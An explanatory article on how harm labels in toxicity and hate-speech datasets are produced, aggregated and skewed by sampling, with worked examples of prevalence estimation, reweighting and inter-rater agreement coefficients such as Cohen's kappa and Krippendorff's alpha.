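# Label reliability and skew in annotated harmful-content datasets

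## How a text gets its harm label

Datasets of harmful text are collections of posts, comments or chatbot conversations, each with a judgment of whether, or how badly, it could do harm. Researchers and companies use them to train and test classifiers that flag abuse, and to train and evaluate language models. The judgments come from raters (called annotators in much of the literature), who may be people or language models. A harm rating is one rater's judgment of one text. A dataset's builder usually collects several ratings per text and merges them into an aggregated label, which is often all that later users see.

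Hate speech, toxicity and abuse have no agreed definitions, so each dataset's builders have to decide which property, or construct, the label should capture. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful, abusive and offensive text in 36 languages. The builders adopted an earlier definition for 71 datasets, wrote their own for 41 and gave none for the other 23.

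### From a Reddit thread to a rated comment

A Reddit user commenting on a news story about Ukrainians who joined the Pride parade in Warsaw asks why Ukrainians think it acceptable to protest in a country that is not theirs. The comment contains no slur or threat, but *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) includes it in a dataset of Reddit threads with a label that marks a toxic implication.

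Schouten and colleagues began with just under 4.5 million comments that other researchers had scraped from posts about fifteen major events. They cut the discussions into chains of replies, ideally five comments long, so that a rater could read each comment together with what it answered. Paying people to read all the comments was not feasible, and most were probably harmless, so GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, first screened the chains, and the researchers kept the roughly 10% that it classed as toxic. The screening prompt asked whether a comment was hate speech, while the human raters later judged more broadly whether it might come across as toxic, polarizing or negative toward a group or individual. The researchers relied on the model's tendency to flag too much to keep the subtler cases in, but human raters never saw any that it missed. Keyword search, which the builders of 73 of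 the 135 surveyed datasets used, also leaves out harmful texts that don't contain the keywords.

Raters work from an annotation scheme, which contains the definitions, the labels or scale, and the instructions. In ToxiREX, raters answered questions in a fixed order. They first decided whether a comment might be toxic and whether it argued against the previous comment. If both answers were no, they moved on to the next comment. Otherwise, they decided whether rude words were the only thing wrong with it. Raters who saw a toxic implication had to write it out, then say whom it concerned and what it attributed to them. The published consensus on the Warsaw comment is that its author accuses Ukrainian refugees of behaving badly, compared with Polish citizens, by joining a protest abroad.

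Labeling schemes seldom work on the first attempt. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend pilot rounds in which a small team labels a batch with many difficult cases and the builder rewrites the instructions wherever the team had trouble. They warn that experts who run the pilot may rely on knowledge that ordinary raters lack. If the instructions change later, labels from before and after the change may not match.

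In ToxiREX, three people rated each of just under 3,000 comments in six languages, and GPT-4o alone labeled the other 125,000 or so. Experts rated the English and Dutch comments. Students rated the other four languages after training on two batches of five threads, with a feedback meeting after each batch. Dataset builders who hire strangers online have less contact with their raters and use more checks. For *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a comparison of human and language-model ratings, researchers recruited people on Prolific, gave each 50 sentences and two attention checks, and excluded anyone who failed a check or finished too fast. Such checks catch inattentive raters but not those who read every sentence carefully and have misunderstood the question.

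### Rating formats

The simplest format is a yes/no question. Wang and colleagues found it in 34 datasets, and another 43 begin with a yes/no question and go on to finer categories. A yes/no question is quick but doesn't record severity, so a call for genocide and a sneer get the same "yes". The builder also can't tell whether a "no" came from a mild text or a tolerant rater. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) argues for a continuous score, derived from several component labels, that runs from genocidal speech through neutral language to supportive speech.

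Category labels give more detail about the kind of harm. In 24 of the surveyed datasets, raters had to choose one category from a list, which works badly for a post that attacks Muslim women, where religion and gender both apply. Only four datasets let raters pick several labels from a flat list. This accommodates overlapping targets but doesn't record how severe the harm is, so the dataset's builder still has to decide whether an insult plus an attack on someone's identity is more harmful than a single threat.

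Ordered scales let raters record degrees of harm. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), researchers collected fifteen ratings for each of 25,500 comments, on a scale of −2 ("very toxic"), −1 ("toxic"), 0 ("unsure") and 1 ("not toxic"). Separate three-point questions covered insults and identity attacks. The prompt for language-model raters in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) has nearly the same four options, with "hard to say" between "not toxic" and "toxic". Averaging such numbers counts doubt as a middling degree of toxicity, although a rater may well be torn between "very toxic" and "a joke between friends". A mean also treats the steps on a scale as equal, but nothing guarantees that the distance from 1 to 2 equals the distance from 3 to 4. Raters also favor different parts of a scale, and, as *You are an expert annotator* (2024) points out, a single rater may read the scale differently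 after seeing more examples.

A slider from 0 to 100 lets a rater score one comment 62 and another 67, but the difference may not be meaningful. *Baby Bear* (2024) cites earlier survey research in which sliders and ordinary point scales differed little in reliability or completion time. That research used general web and self-report surveys, so it is only indirect evidence about harm ratings. A slider also replaces verbal labels such as "very toxic", which have a rough shared meaning, with numbers that have none unless the dataset builder supplies one.

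Comparison avoids numbers altogether. In best-worst scaling a rater sees four comments and picks the most and the least offensive. If A is the most offensive and D the least, then A ranks above B, C and D, and both B and C rank above D. One answer thus settles five of the six possible pairs, with only B against C left open. Each comment appears in several sets of four, and its score is

score = (picks as most offensive − picks as least offensive) ÷ number of appearances.

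If a comment appears eight times and annotators pick it as the most offensive five times and the least offensive once, its score is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5, on a range from −1 to 1. *Ruddit* (2021) used this method to score the offensiveness of Reddit comments.

The evidence that best-worst scaling is reliable is good but comes from an easier task, judging how positive or negative terms are. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), it was about as reliable with a total of three answers for every term as a rating scale was with ten ratings per term. But each best-worst answer requires reading four items, which makes twelve readings per term against ten. With long comments, where reading takes most of the time, best-worst scaling could lose its cost advantage. Its scores are also relative, because annotators must pick a "most offensive" comment even from four polite ones. A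 builder who needs to know which comments to remove therefore has to find a cutoff by other means.

### From several ratings to one label

Suppose five raters score a comment 0, 1, 1, 3 and 4 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (extremely harmful). The median is 1, and the mean is 1.8, which rounds to 2, a score no rater chose. If the dataset builder counts any score of 1 or more as a flag, four of the five raters flag the comment and the majority label is "harmful". With a cutoff of 3, only two flag it and the label is "harmless".

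A second comment with scores of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2 has the same mean of 1.8. Its raters largely agree that it is mildly unpleasant, while two of the five who read the first comment found it seriously harmful. With a cutoff of 2, a majority vote flags the second comment and clears the first. A user who receives only the mean cannot tell the two apart. A soft label, which gives the share of raters in each category, preserves the difference. The first comment has 20% zeros, 40% ones, 20% threes and 20% fours, and the second has 20% ones and 80% twos.

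Builders can also arrive at one label by requiring a supermajority, bringing in an expert or another rater, or having the raters talk it over. A statistical model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates how each rater labels texts of each true category and weights the raters accordingly. The model assumes that every text has a true category, and a rater with unusual but considered views can look just like a careless one. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 publications on text datasets and found only three datasets whose builders reported this kind of aggregation.

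Wang and colleagues counted how the builders of the 135 hate speech datasets dealt with disagreement. Some datasets fall into more than one row.

| How builders dealt with disagreement | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 48 |
| Additional raters | 27 |
| Discussion meeting | 8 |
| Deletion of disputed texts | 9 |
| Other rule | 12 |
| Not applicable | 16 |
| Not reported | 31 |

Deleting the texts that annotators disagree on is the hardest of these methods to defend. It removes the borderline cases, so the remaining texts look easier to judge than those a classifier will have to handle. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) reports that low-agreement texts still helped to train classifiers for offensive language, which would be unlikely if their labels were random.

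The last step is releasing the dataset. Klie and colleagues advise builders to publish the individual ratings alongside the aggregated label, so that users with other purposes can choose a different cutoff. Some builders publish only the identifiers of posts, to protect the people who wrote them. When a user or platform deletes a post, its text is then lost from the dataset. Since platforms deliberately remove abusive posts, such a dataset may well lose harmful texts faster than harmless ones.

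### Why raters disagree

The scores of 0 and 4 in the example could have several explanations. One rater may have misread the comment or clicked the wrong button. The comment may be ambiguous. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the case of a reclaimed slur, where a rater would have to know who wrote the text to tell whether it is hate speech. The instructions may have a gap, such as a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't cover quotation. Or the raters may have understood both the comment and the instructions but disagree about what is harmful.

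Annotators may disagree because of slips, missing context, unclear instructions or different values. A dataset builder can reduce slips with training and checks, supply context for an ambiguous text, and rewrite an unclear instruction. These steps don't remove differences in values, and a majority vote only determines whose values the label reflects. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) set out a similar division for safety labels and looked for its parts in DICES, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. For each rater, they fitted a small set of rules that predicted the rater's labels from the content of the conversation, then compared those rules with ones fitted to expert labels. In an earlier test on two simulated raters, one told to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe,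 the rules showed the difference.

Raters in DICES were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply. Some misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the reply was fine. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. The experts had called such replies safe, but the safety policy did not clearly say whether changing the subject was enough, so it is hard to call these raters wrong. A third kind of case looks more like a difference of values. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot answered warmly, then steered the talk to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more inclined to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues concede that unclear policy is often hard to tell apart from differing values, because a builder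 who clarifies a policy usually has to take a side.

After rating, the English-language raters of ToxiREX reviewed 47 comments, corrected their mistakes and classified the remaining disagreements. All three had originally given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. Once they had fixed the errors and set aside answers that were different but equally correct, agreement reached at least 72% on every question. They attributed most of the remaining disagreements to defensible differences of interpretation. This is encouraging, but the sample favors agreement because it contains only comments on which all three had already agreed about the first four questions, including whether the comment might be toxic at all. Raters who can see their colleagues' answers may also judge them generously.

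Giving a rater the same text twice is a check that takes less work. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes comparing raters with themselves as well as with each other. If two raters disagree and each gives the same answer again later, they more likely hold different beliefs. If their own answers change, the more likely cause is error or a difficult text. The check cannot catch a consistent misunderstanding, like that of the DICES raters who judged the wrong half of the conversation.

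### Prescribing one reading or collecting many

Whether disagreement between raters is a fault depends on what the dataset's builder wants. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of annotation scheme. In a prescriptive scheme, the builder writes down one view of what counts as harmful, and raters apply it even if they disagree with it. In a descriptive scheme, the builder asks raters for their own views. For an experiment, Röttger and colleagues wrote a prescriptive question, "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a link to detailed criteria, and a descriptive one, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?"

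A social media company that needs a classifier to enforce its content policy wants prescriptive labels, which apply a single view of what counts as harmful. When raters disagree, either a rater misapplied the criteria or the criteria were inadequate, and the company can act on either. Raters in the experiment agreed much more when they had detailed criteria. But somebody has to choose the single view, and no set of criteria covers every post, so raters use their own judgment on the rest.

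Descriptive schemes suit a researcher who wants to know how opinion divides. Low agreement may then be the finding itself, and a majority vote would discard it. But the builder has to say whose opinion the ratings represent and recruit enough of those people. Röttger and colleagues think it takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per text to capture a representative spread, far more than the usual three or five. Yet of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 78 have no demographic information about their raters, and 69 have no clear account of quality checks.

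Many datasets fall between the two kinds. Röttger and colleagues placed eleven English-language datasets along the range and could not assign two of them, both widely used hate speech corpora, to either kind. In one of these two, raters had eleven detailed criteria, but one criterion was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, and raters had to decide for themselves what counted as problematic. When raters disagree over such a criterion, the dataset's builder can't treat the disagreement as a measure of rater error or as a survey of opinion.

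### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which raters would give the same texts the same labels if they labeled them again, and validity is how well the labels capture the construct they are meant to measure. Dataset builders can test reliability directly by repeating the labeling, or estimate it from agreement between raters, usually with a statistic that corrects for chance. They have no comparable way to measure validity, because there is no independent record of how hateful a comment is.

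A simple rule can make labels highly reliable but not valid. Raters told to mark as hateful every comment that contains a swear word will agree almost perfectly, today and next month. But they will also mark friends who swear at each other in fun, and miss a politely worded claim that some group is subhuman. Labels can also be valid in a limited sense without being reliable. If a builder asks a well-chosen question about toxicity but collects only one answer per comment, from a large and varied crowd, the answers could be right on average and so give a fair estimate of how toxic a forum is as a whole. The label on any single comment, though, would depend on who happened to read it. Klie and colleagues hold that reliability is necessary for validity, which seems right for labels on individual texts. Under a descriptive scheme, reliability requires a second group of raters from the same population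 to divide in roughly the same proportions, however sharply its members disagree.

Labels can depart from a dataset builder's own definition without anyone noticing. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024), in *DEFVERIFY*, checked six well-known hate speech datasets for this mismatch. They broke each published definition into parts, such as which groups count as targets and whether insults to a group are enough, then trained classifiers on the labels and ran them on simple test sentences for each part. The definition for Davidson and colleagues' 2017 dataset covers incitement to violence, incitement to hatred and insults to a group. Classifiers trained on its labels did well on incitement to violence but only moderately on the other two. This only suggests a problem with the labels, because a classifier can fail for unrelated reasons, so Khurana and colleagues then searched the training texts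 for thin coverage and inconsistent labeling. The definition also names no target groups, so raters had to decide for themselves whether a crude generalization about white men was hate speech.

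## What label counts show, and what sampling put there

Papers that introduce a dataset usually give a table of label counts, and some add a histogram of harm scores. Most of these datasets are skewed, with many harmless texts and few harmful ones. The skew may reflect how rare harmful texts are on the platform, how the builder picked texts, or where the builder set the cutoff between "harmless" and "harmful". A prevalence of 8% could come from a hostile forum, a mild forum that the builder searched for abuse, or a mild forum with a low cutoff for "harmful".

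### Counts and cutoffs in Civil Comments

Civil Comments is useful for studying cutoffs because its builders seem to have used a whole archive instead of searching for abuse. The comments come from about 50 English-language news sites, and the company that hosted them closed in 2017. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released ratings for about 1.8 million of them in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic", and answered further questions about subtypes such as insults. Usually ten people rated a comment, and its score on each label is the share who flagged it. Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues (2023) applied a cutoff of one half to a slightly larger release of 1,999,516 comments in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*.

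| Label | Comments | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 159,782 | 7.99% |
| Insult | 118,079 | 5.91% |
| Identity attack | 14,761 | 0.74% |
| Obscene | 10,671 | 0.53% |
| Sexually explicit | 5,127 | 0.26% |
| Threat | 4,725 | 0.24% |
| Severe toxicity | 13 | 0.0007% |

The count in the last row is small partly because of the cutoff. If four of ten raters call a comment severely toxic, it scores 0.4 and is counted the same as a comment that nobody found severe. Duchêne and colleagues dropped the label from their experiments, which was sensible with 13 examples. But the count is poor evidence that news sites get only 13 severely toxic comments in two million.

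The toxicity count also varies. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, report 50,350 toxic comments out of 1,999,514 for the same corpus, or 2.5%. The comments are the same, so the lower share is most likely due to a stricter cutoff. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, studied comments that divide raters and oversampled those that between 20% and 80% of raters had flagged, which raised the toxic share to 37% of 142,658 comments. A reader who saw 2.5%, 8% and 37% in separate papers could easily think the figures described three different websites.

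A histogram of the scores shows how much the share of comments labeled toxic depends on the cutoff. With ten raters, a score can take only eleven values (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on), so the gaps between the bars are meaningless. Yadav describes about 70% of ordinary Civil Comments traffic as non-toxic. Because 92% of comments fall below a cutoff of 0.5, the 70% presumably refers to comments that no rater flagged. If so, about 22% of comments got some flags but too few to count as toxic at that cutoff, and a dataset builder who counted any flagged comment as toxic would report a prevalence of 30% rather than 8%.

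The rule for combining ratings matters as much as the cutoff. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) collected five ratings per comment on a scale from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic". By median rating, 53% of the comments were not at all toxic and 1% were extremely toxic. By highest rating, the scores spread fairly evenly over the scale, often because a single rater disagreed with the other four. If raters pick the top of the scale by mistake 3% of the time, a harmless comment has a 14% chance of a top score under the highest-rating rule with five raters (1 − 0.97⁵) and a 26% chance with ten. Under the median rule, three of the five raters would have to make the same mistake, which happens about once in 4,000 comments.

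### How builders find enough harmful texts

If 1% of comments are hateful, a builder who wants 1,000 hateful comments has to pay for about 100,000 comments to be rated. Few builders do this, and the most common shortcut is keyword search. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 26 draw on pages or accounts that attract abuse, 25 on users who post it, and seven on scores from an existing model. Builders combined several methods for 47 of the datasets.

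Selecting comments by subject alone can greatly change the prevalence of toxicity. In Civil Comments, 28.4% of the comments that mention homosexual people are toxic, against 8.0% overall. A dataset of only those comments would have more than three times the share of toxic comments, even with the same raters and cutoff. The 28.4% may itself partly reflect selection, since Borkan and colleagues had raters label identities in only 450,000 comments and used models to preselect some of them.

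Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, compared six older datasets that differ in how their builders found texts. In boosted random sampling, builders start with a random sample and then raise the share of abuse. For a dataset of Wikipedia comments later used in a Kaggle contest, they did this by adding comments from users blocked for personal attacks. In biased sampling, builders use no random sample and collect texts through search terms or from pages where they expect abuse. Wiegand and colleagues also counted how many of the abusive texts contained at least one word from a list of abusive words.

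| Dataset | Source | Sampling | Texts | Abusive | Abusive texts with a listed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | Boosted random | 312,737 | 9.6% | 76.9% |
| Founta | Twitter | Boosted random | 59,357 | 14.1% | 75.9% |
| Razavi | Several | Boosted random | 1,525 | 31.9% | 64.7% |
| Warner | Several | Biased | 3,438 | 14.3% | 51.3% |
| Waseem | Twitter | Biased | 16,165 | 35.3% | 44.4% |
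| Kumar | Facebook | Biased | 15,000 | 58.1% | 32.7% |

None of these percentages measures how common abuse is on a platform. Founta and colleagues estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, but 14.1% of their dataset is. In the Waseem dataset, also from Twitter, the figure is 35.3%. In the datasets with biased sampling, a larger share of the abuse also uses no abusive words, as when a stereotype is stated politely.

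The topic search used for the Waseem dataset brought in many tweets about women as football commentators, and the words most strongly associated with abuse in the dataset include "commentator", "football" and "announcer". Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 randomly chosen new tweets that contained "football" or "sport". The classifier labeled 70% of them abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were. The label counts also don't show how few people wrote the abuse. Two accounts posted more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one account posted 99% of the racist ones.

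The six datasets come from different sites, however, so the sampling method may not explain all the differences between them. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tested this by drawing random and topic-based samples of 20,000 texts from the same collection. In Civil Comments, 8.1% of a random sample was abusive. The share was 9.3% when they chose comments by a wide list of words such as "immigration" and "feminism", and 13.6% when they chose comments that mention Trump. In the Wikipedia comments, topic sampling lowered the share from 9.5% to 6.2%. Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the texts can matter more than the sampling method. But their test was mild because they could only sample from existing collections, and someone who builds a dataset by seeking out hostile Facebook pages could raise the share of abuse much further. Their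 results better support the conclusion that topic sampling has no predictable effect on prevalence, so dataset users can't correct for it with a standard adjustment.

Searching for slurs and swear words finds many offensive posts, but *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) reports that it lowers the share of those posts that are abusive, presumably because people often swear without attacking anyone. The method also requires a good word list, which many languages lack. For *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), researchers picked a few seed words by hand, covering political, religious and non-abusive text as well as abuse. They then widened the search with a vector space, a numerical map in which similar texts lie close together.

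### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) built the Measuring Hate Speech corpus from 50,000 Reddit, Twitter and YouTube comments. They divided the spectrum from genocidal to supportive speech into eight levels, five of them hateful, and aimed for 12.5% of the comments at each level. They estimated that hate speech made up under 1% of online comments, so they needed a way to find many hateful comments, and they wanted to do it without a keyword filter.

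They first trained two models on a pilot set of 4,000 labeled comments. One estimated whether a comment mentions an identity group, and the other estimated how hateful it is. They used these scores to sort the roughly 54 million comments they had collected into five bins.

| Bin | Identity group mentioned? | Predicted hatefulness | Expected content | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Not used | Irrelevant comments | Undersampled |
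| 2 | Yes | Low | Support and counterspeech | Heavily oversampled |
| 3 | Yes | Moderate | Neutral comments | Undersampled |
| 4 | Yes | High | Mild or moderate hate speech | Heavily oversampled |
| 5 | Yes | Very high | Violent hate speech | Heavily oversampled |

A coded insult that neither model detected would go into the first bin. But Kennedy and colleagues gave every comment some chance of selection, so a few such insults could still reach the raters.

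### Reweighting a sample

When a dataset's builder knows each text's chance of selection, a user can correct for the oversampling. Suppose a platform has a million texts and a classifier flags 50,000 of them. If 16% of the flagged texts and 0.2% of the other 950,000 are hateful, the platform has 8,000 flagged and 1,900 unflagged hateful texts. The total is 9,900, a prevalence of about 1%.

The builder takes 500 texts at random from each bin. On average, 80 of the flagged texts and one of the others will be hateful, so the dataset of 1,000 texts has a prevalence of 8.1%. This is eight times the platform's rate, even though the raters made no mistakes.

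A flagged text had a chance of 500 in 50,000, or 1 in 100, of getting into the sample. Any other text had a chance of 500 in 950,000, or 1 in 1,900. In inverse probability weighting, each text stands for as many texts as its chance of selection implies. If yᵢ is 1 for a hateful text and 0 for any other, and πᵢ is the text's chance of selection, then

estimated prevalence = Σ(yᵢ/πᵢ) ÷ Σ(1/πᵢ).

Here the numerator is 80 × 100 + 1 × 1,900 = 9,900 and the denominator is one million, which gives the correct 0.99%.

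This estimate depends heavily on the one hateful text from the unflagged bin. About 37% of samples of 500 from that bin would contain no hateful text, which would lower the estimate to 0.8%. Two hateful texts would raise it to 1.18%. A single mistaken "hateful" label in that bin adds 0.19 percentage points, nearly a fifth of the true prevalence. A dataset builder who mainly wants to know the prevalence should therefore spend more of the budget on unflagged texts, even though raters will find very few hateful texts there.

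Weighting can make a sample representative only of the pool it was drawn from. Kennedy and colleagues collected English comments of 4 to 600 characters, and their YouTube comments came from videos near the 300 largest US cities. Weighting their corpus would estimate how much hate speech that pool contains, not how much there is on social media as a whole. When a dataset is built by keyword search, texts without the keywords have no chance of being selected, so weighting cannot correct for their absence.

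Yadav took a simpler precaution and included 24,965 randomly drawn comments, marked as such, alongside the oversampled ones. Anyone who needs a population figure can use only the random comments. Oversampling also matters to people who train classifiers. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) suggests that training on samples rich in abuse may lead classifiers to flag too many harmless tweets.

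### Severity scores in a safety benchmark

Datasets for testing AI systems often aren't drawn from a platform, so there is no natural prevalence to recover. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 3,801 pairs of an image and a text prompt that together make a harmful request. Shi and colleagues took suitable pairs from two earlier benchmarks, then wrote and generated more until each of nine kinds of risk, such as fraud and hate speech, made up 7.4% to 14.8% of the set. They also balanced the set by how well the image and the text conceal the harmful purpose.

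GPT-4o scored the severity of the harm from 0 to 10. The mean is 5.08, with 22.9% of pairs in the minor band (1 to 3), 46.2% in the moderate band (4 to 6) and 30.8% in the severe band (7 to 10). The severe band covers four scores and the others cover three, so an even spread from 1 to 10 would put 40% of pairs in the severe band. The distribution mostly reflects which risks Shi and colleagues included and how GPT-4o scored them. We can learn very little from it about the severity of real requests to chatbots. The same is true of Anthropic's red-team conversations, in which people set out to provoke harmful replies, and of PluriHarms, whose builders oversampled borderline prompts.

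The histogram's 3,801 scores also shouldn't count as 3,801 independent ratings. Shi and colleagues reasoned that a request is equally harmful however well its author disguises it, so they had GPT-4o score only two of the nine combinations of image and text concealment and copied the scores to the rest. Each combination holds about 11% of the pairs, so GPT-4o scored roughly 850 of them directly. Copying makes sense for harm that depends only on the request, but it also repeats any errors in the original scores.

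### Overlapping labels

In a multi-label dataset, one text can count under several labels, and the counts don't show how often this happens. *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (2024) gives counts for a part of Civil Comments that contains 7,671 toxic comments. Of these, 5,769 are labeled as insults, 664 as identity attacks, 525 as obscene, 224 as threats and 201 as sexually explicit. The subtype counts add up to 7,383, so at least 288 toxic comments have no subtype, and more if any comment has two or more.

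The counts for two labels only set limits on how many texts have both. If A texts have one label and B have the other, out of N in total, the overlap is at least A + B − N (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of A and B. Among 1,000 toxic texts with 700 insults and 500 threats, between 200 and 500 are both. For the insults and identity attacks in Civil Comments, the limits are 0 and 664, so anywhere from none to all of the identity attacks could also be insults.

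Some overlap between labels is easy to see in the texts. The paper's example of an obscene comment also proposes shooting a man and dumping him in an inlet, which most people would call a threat. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, ratings for calls to violence and calls to genocide have a correlation of 0.93, so separate counts for the two are largely redundant. Dataset builders can show how much labels overlap by publishing counts for each combination of labels.

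### Rare labels

Suppose that raters find 12 threats in a random sample of 1,000 texts. The prevalence in the sample is 1.2%, but another sample of 1,000 would probably give a different count. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty for small proportions, has

center = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the proportion in the sample, n is the number of texts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.012 and n = 1,000, the center is 1.39% and the half-width 0.70%, so the interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.1%. The upper end is three times the lower. If a second forum had 20 threats in 1,000 texts, the difference could easily be chance.

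The uncertainty in a prevalence estimate depends mainly on the number of positives. As a rough rule, the standard error of a count is its square root, so 12 positives give a relative error of about 29% and 100 positives give 10%. At a prevalence of 1.2%, finding 100 positives takes more than 8,000 texts. A sample of 1,000 texts without a single threat is still compatible with a prevalence of up to about 0.3%.

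The interval is also valid only if each text is a separate draw and each label is correct. The 1,915 racist tweets by one account in the Waseem dataset are closer to a single observation about that account than to 1,915 observations about racism on Twitter. If raters wrongly flag 1% of harmless texts as threats, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten false threats, so most of the 12 could be mistakes.

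### Different ratings behind the same counts

Texts in the same bar of a histogram can have very different ratings, like the two comments that shared a mean of 1.8. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) give the example of an April Fools' joke about Donald Trump and fake news. On a scale from 0 (not offensive) to 2 (offensive), three raters gave it 0 and three gave it 2.

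Zhang and Çöltekin propose an opposition index to pick out such cases:

index = 2 × min(share of low ratings, share of high ratings) × (1 − share of middle ratings).

The joke scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, the maximum, while a comment with six middle ratings has the same mean but scores 0. Each comment has only four to six raters, so one more rating can change the index a lot. This makes the index better for finding texts that need more ratings than for measuring how divided people are.

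Yes/no labels have the same problem. Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 texts and each flags 50 as harmful. Both would report a prevalence of 5%, even if they flagged none of the same texts. In that case, they would still agree on 900 of the 1,000 texts, because neither flagged them. This is why agreement statistics usually correct for chance, but the correction leads to the prevalence paradox, in which raters who agree on nearly every text still get a low score.

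## How agreement between raters is calculated

The two raters in the earlier example each flag 50 of 1,000 texts but never the same one. Their raw agreement, the share of texts to which both give the same label, is 0.90. If each had picked 50 texts at random, they would have agreed slightly more often, on 90.5% of texts on average. The probability that both would flag a given text is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the probability that both would pass it is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, which add up to 0.905. An agreement coefficient measures how far raters' actual agreement exceeds a chance baseline of this kind.

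### Two raters: Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen proposed the best-known coefficient in 1960:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the raw agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative below that. The two raters above score (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = −0.05.

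For a yes/no label that rater A gives to a share a of the texts and rater B to a share b,

Pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Chance agreement in Cohen's kappa is the agreement we would expect if each rater kept their own flagging rate but ignored the content of the texts. Nobody rates this way, but it gives a baseline in which the two raters' labels are unrelated. Kappa requires exactly two raters who have both labeled every text, and its basic form treats all disagreements as equally bad.

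Kappa cannot reach 1 when two raters flag texts at different rates. Suppose A flags 100 of 1,000 texts, and B flags the same 100 and another 200. Raw agreement is 0.80, Pₑ is 0.66 and kappa is 0.41, the highest value possible at these two rates. A and B may rank the texts in the same order and differ only in their rater threshold, which is how severe a text must be before a given rater flags it. Statistical models of individual raters are designed to estimate such thresholds. Kappa uses each rater's own rate to calculate Pₑ, whereas Scott's pi, an older coefficient, uses the average of the two rates, here 20%. This raises Pₑ to 0.68, so the difference in thresholds lowers pi slightly more than kappa, to 0.375.

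### Several raters: Fleiss' kappa

In 1971 Joseph Fleiss extended Scott's version to any fixed number of raters. Raw agreement for a text is now the share of rater pairs that agree. If x of n raters flag a text, that share is

[x(x − 1) + (n − x)(n − x − 1)] ÷ [n(n − 1)].

Five raters form ten pairs. In a 4–1 split, six pairs agree, for a score of 0.6. In a 3–2 split, four pairs agree, for a score of 0.4. Since 3–2 is the most even split possible, the raw agreement of five raters on a yes/no question is never below 0.4. Pₒ is the average score over all texts, and Pₑ is the sum of the squared shares of each label in the pooled ratings.

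In Young and Moody's *Code as a Weapon* (2026), five language models sorted prompts from eight corpora into requests for working malicious code and requests for information. In RedCode, a corpus of 160 prompts for coding agents, all five models labelled the same 100 prompts as code requests, and one model dissented on each of the other 60. Raw agreement is therefore (100 × 1 + 60 × 0.6) ÷ 160 = 0.85. The 60 dissenting votes are 7.5% of the 800 cast, so Pₑ = 0.925² + 0.075² = 0.861, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.861) ÷ (1 − 0.861) = −0.08.

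Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for every text, though not from the same people. Young and Moody therefore had to leave out 123 prompts that the provider hosting one of the models had blocked under its content policy. Of these, 115 came from one corpus of 520 harmful requests, 22% of its prompts. The blocked prompts are unlikely to be a random selection, so the kappa for that corpus may not hold for the requests that the provider found most objectionable.

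### Missing ratings and ordered scales: Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ.

Dₒ is the average distance between two ratings of the same text, with each text weighted by its number of ratings. Dₑ is the average distance between any two ratings in the dataset. Alpha is 0 when ratings of the same text differ, on average, as much as ratings across the whole dataset.

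Alpha can include any text with at least two ratings, so Young and Moody's blocked prompts could have stayed in with four labels each. But alpha can't supply the missing model's label, so it can handle gaps in the data without solving the problem of raters who skip the hardest texts.

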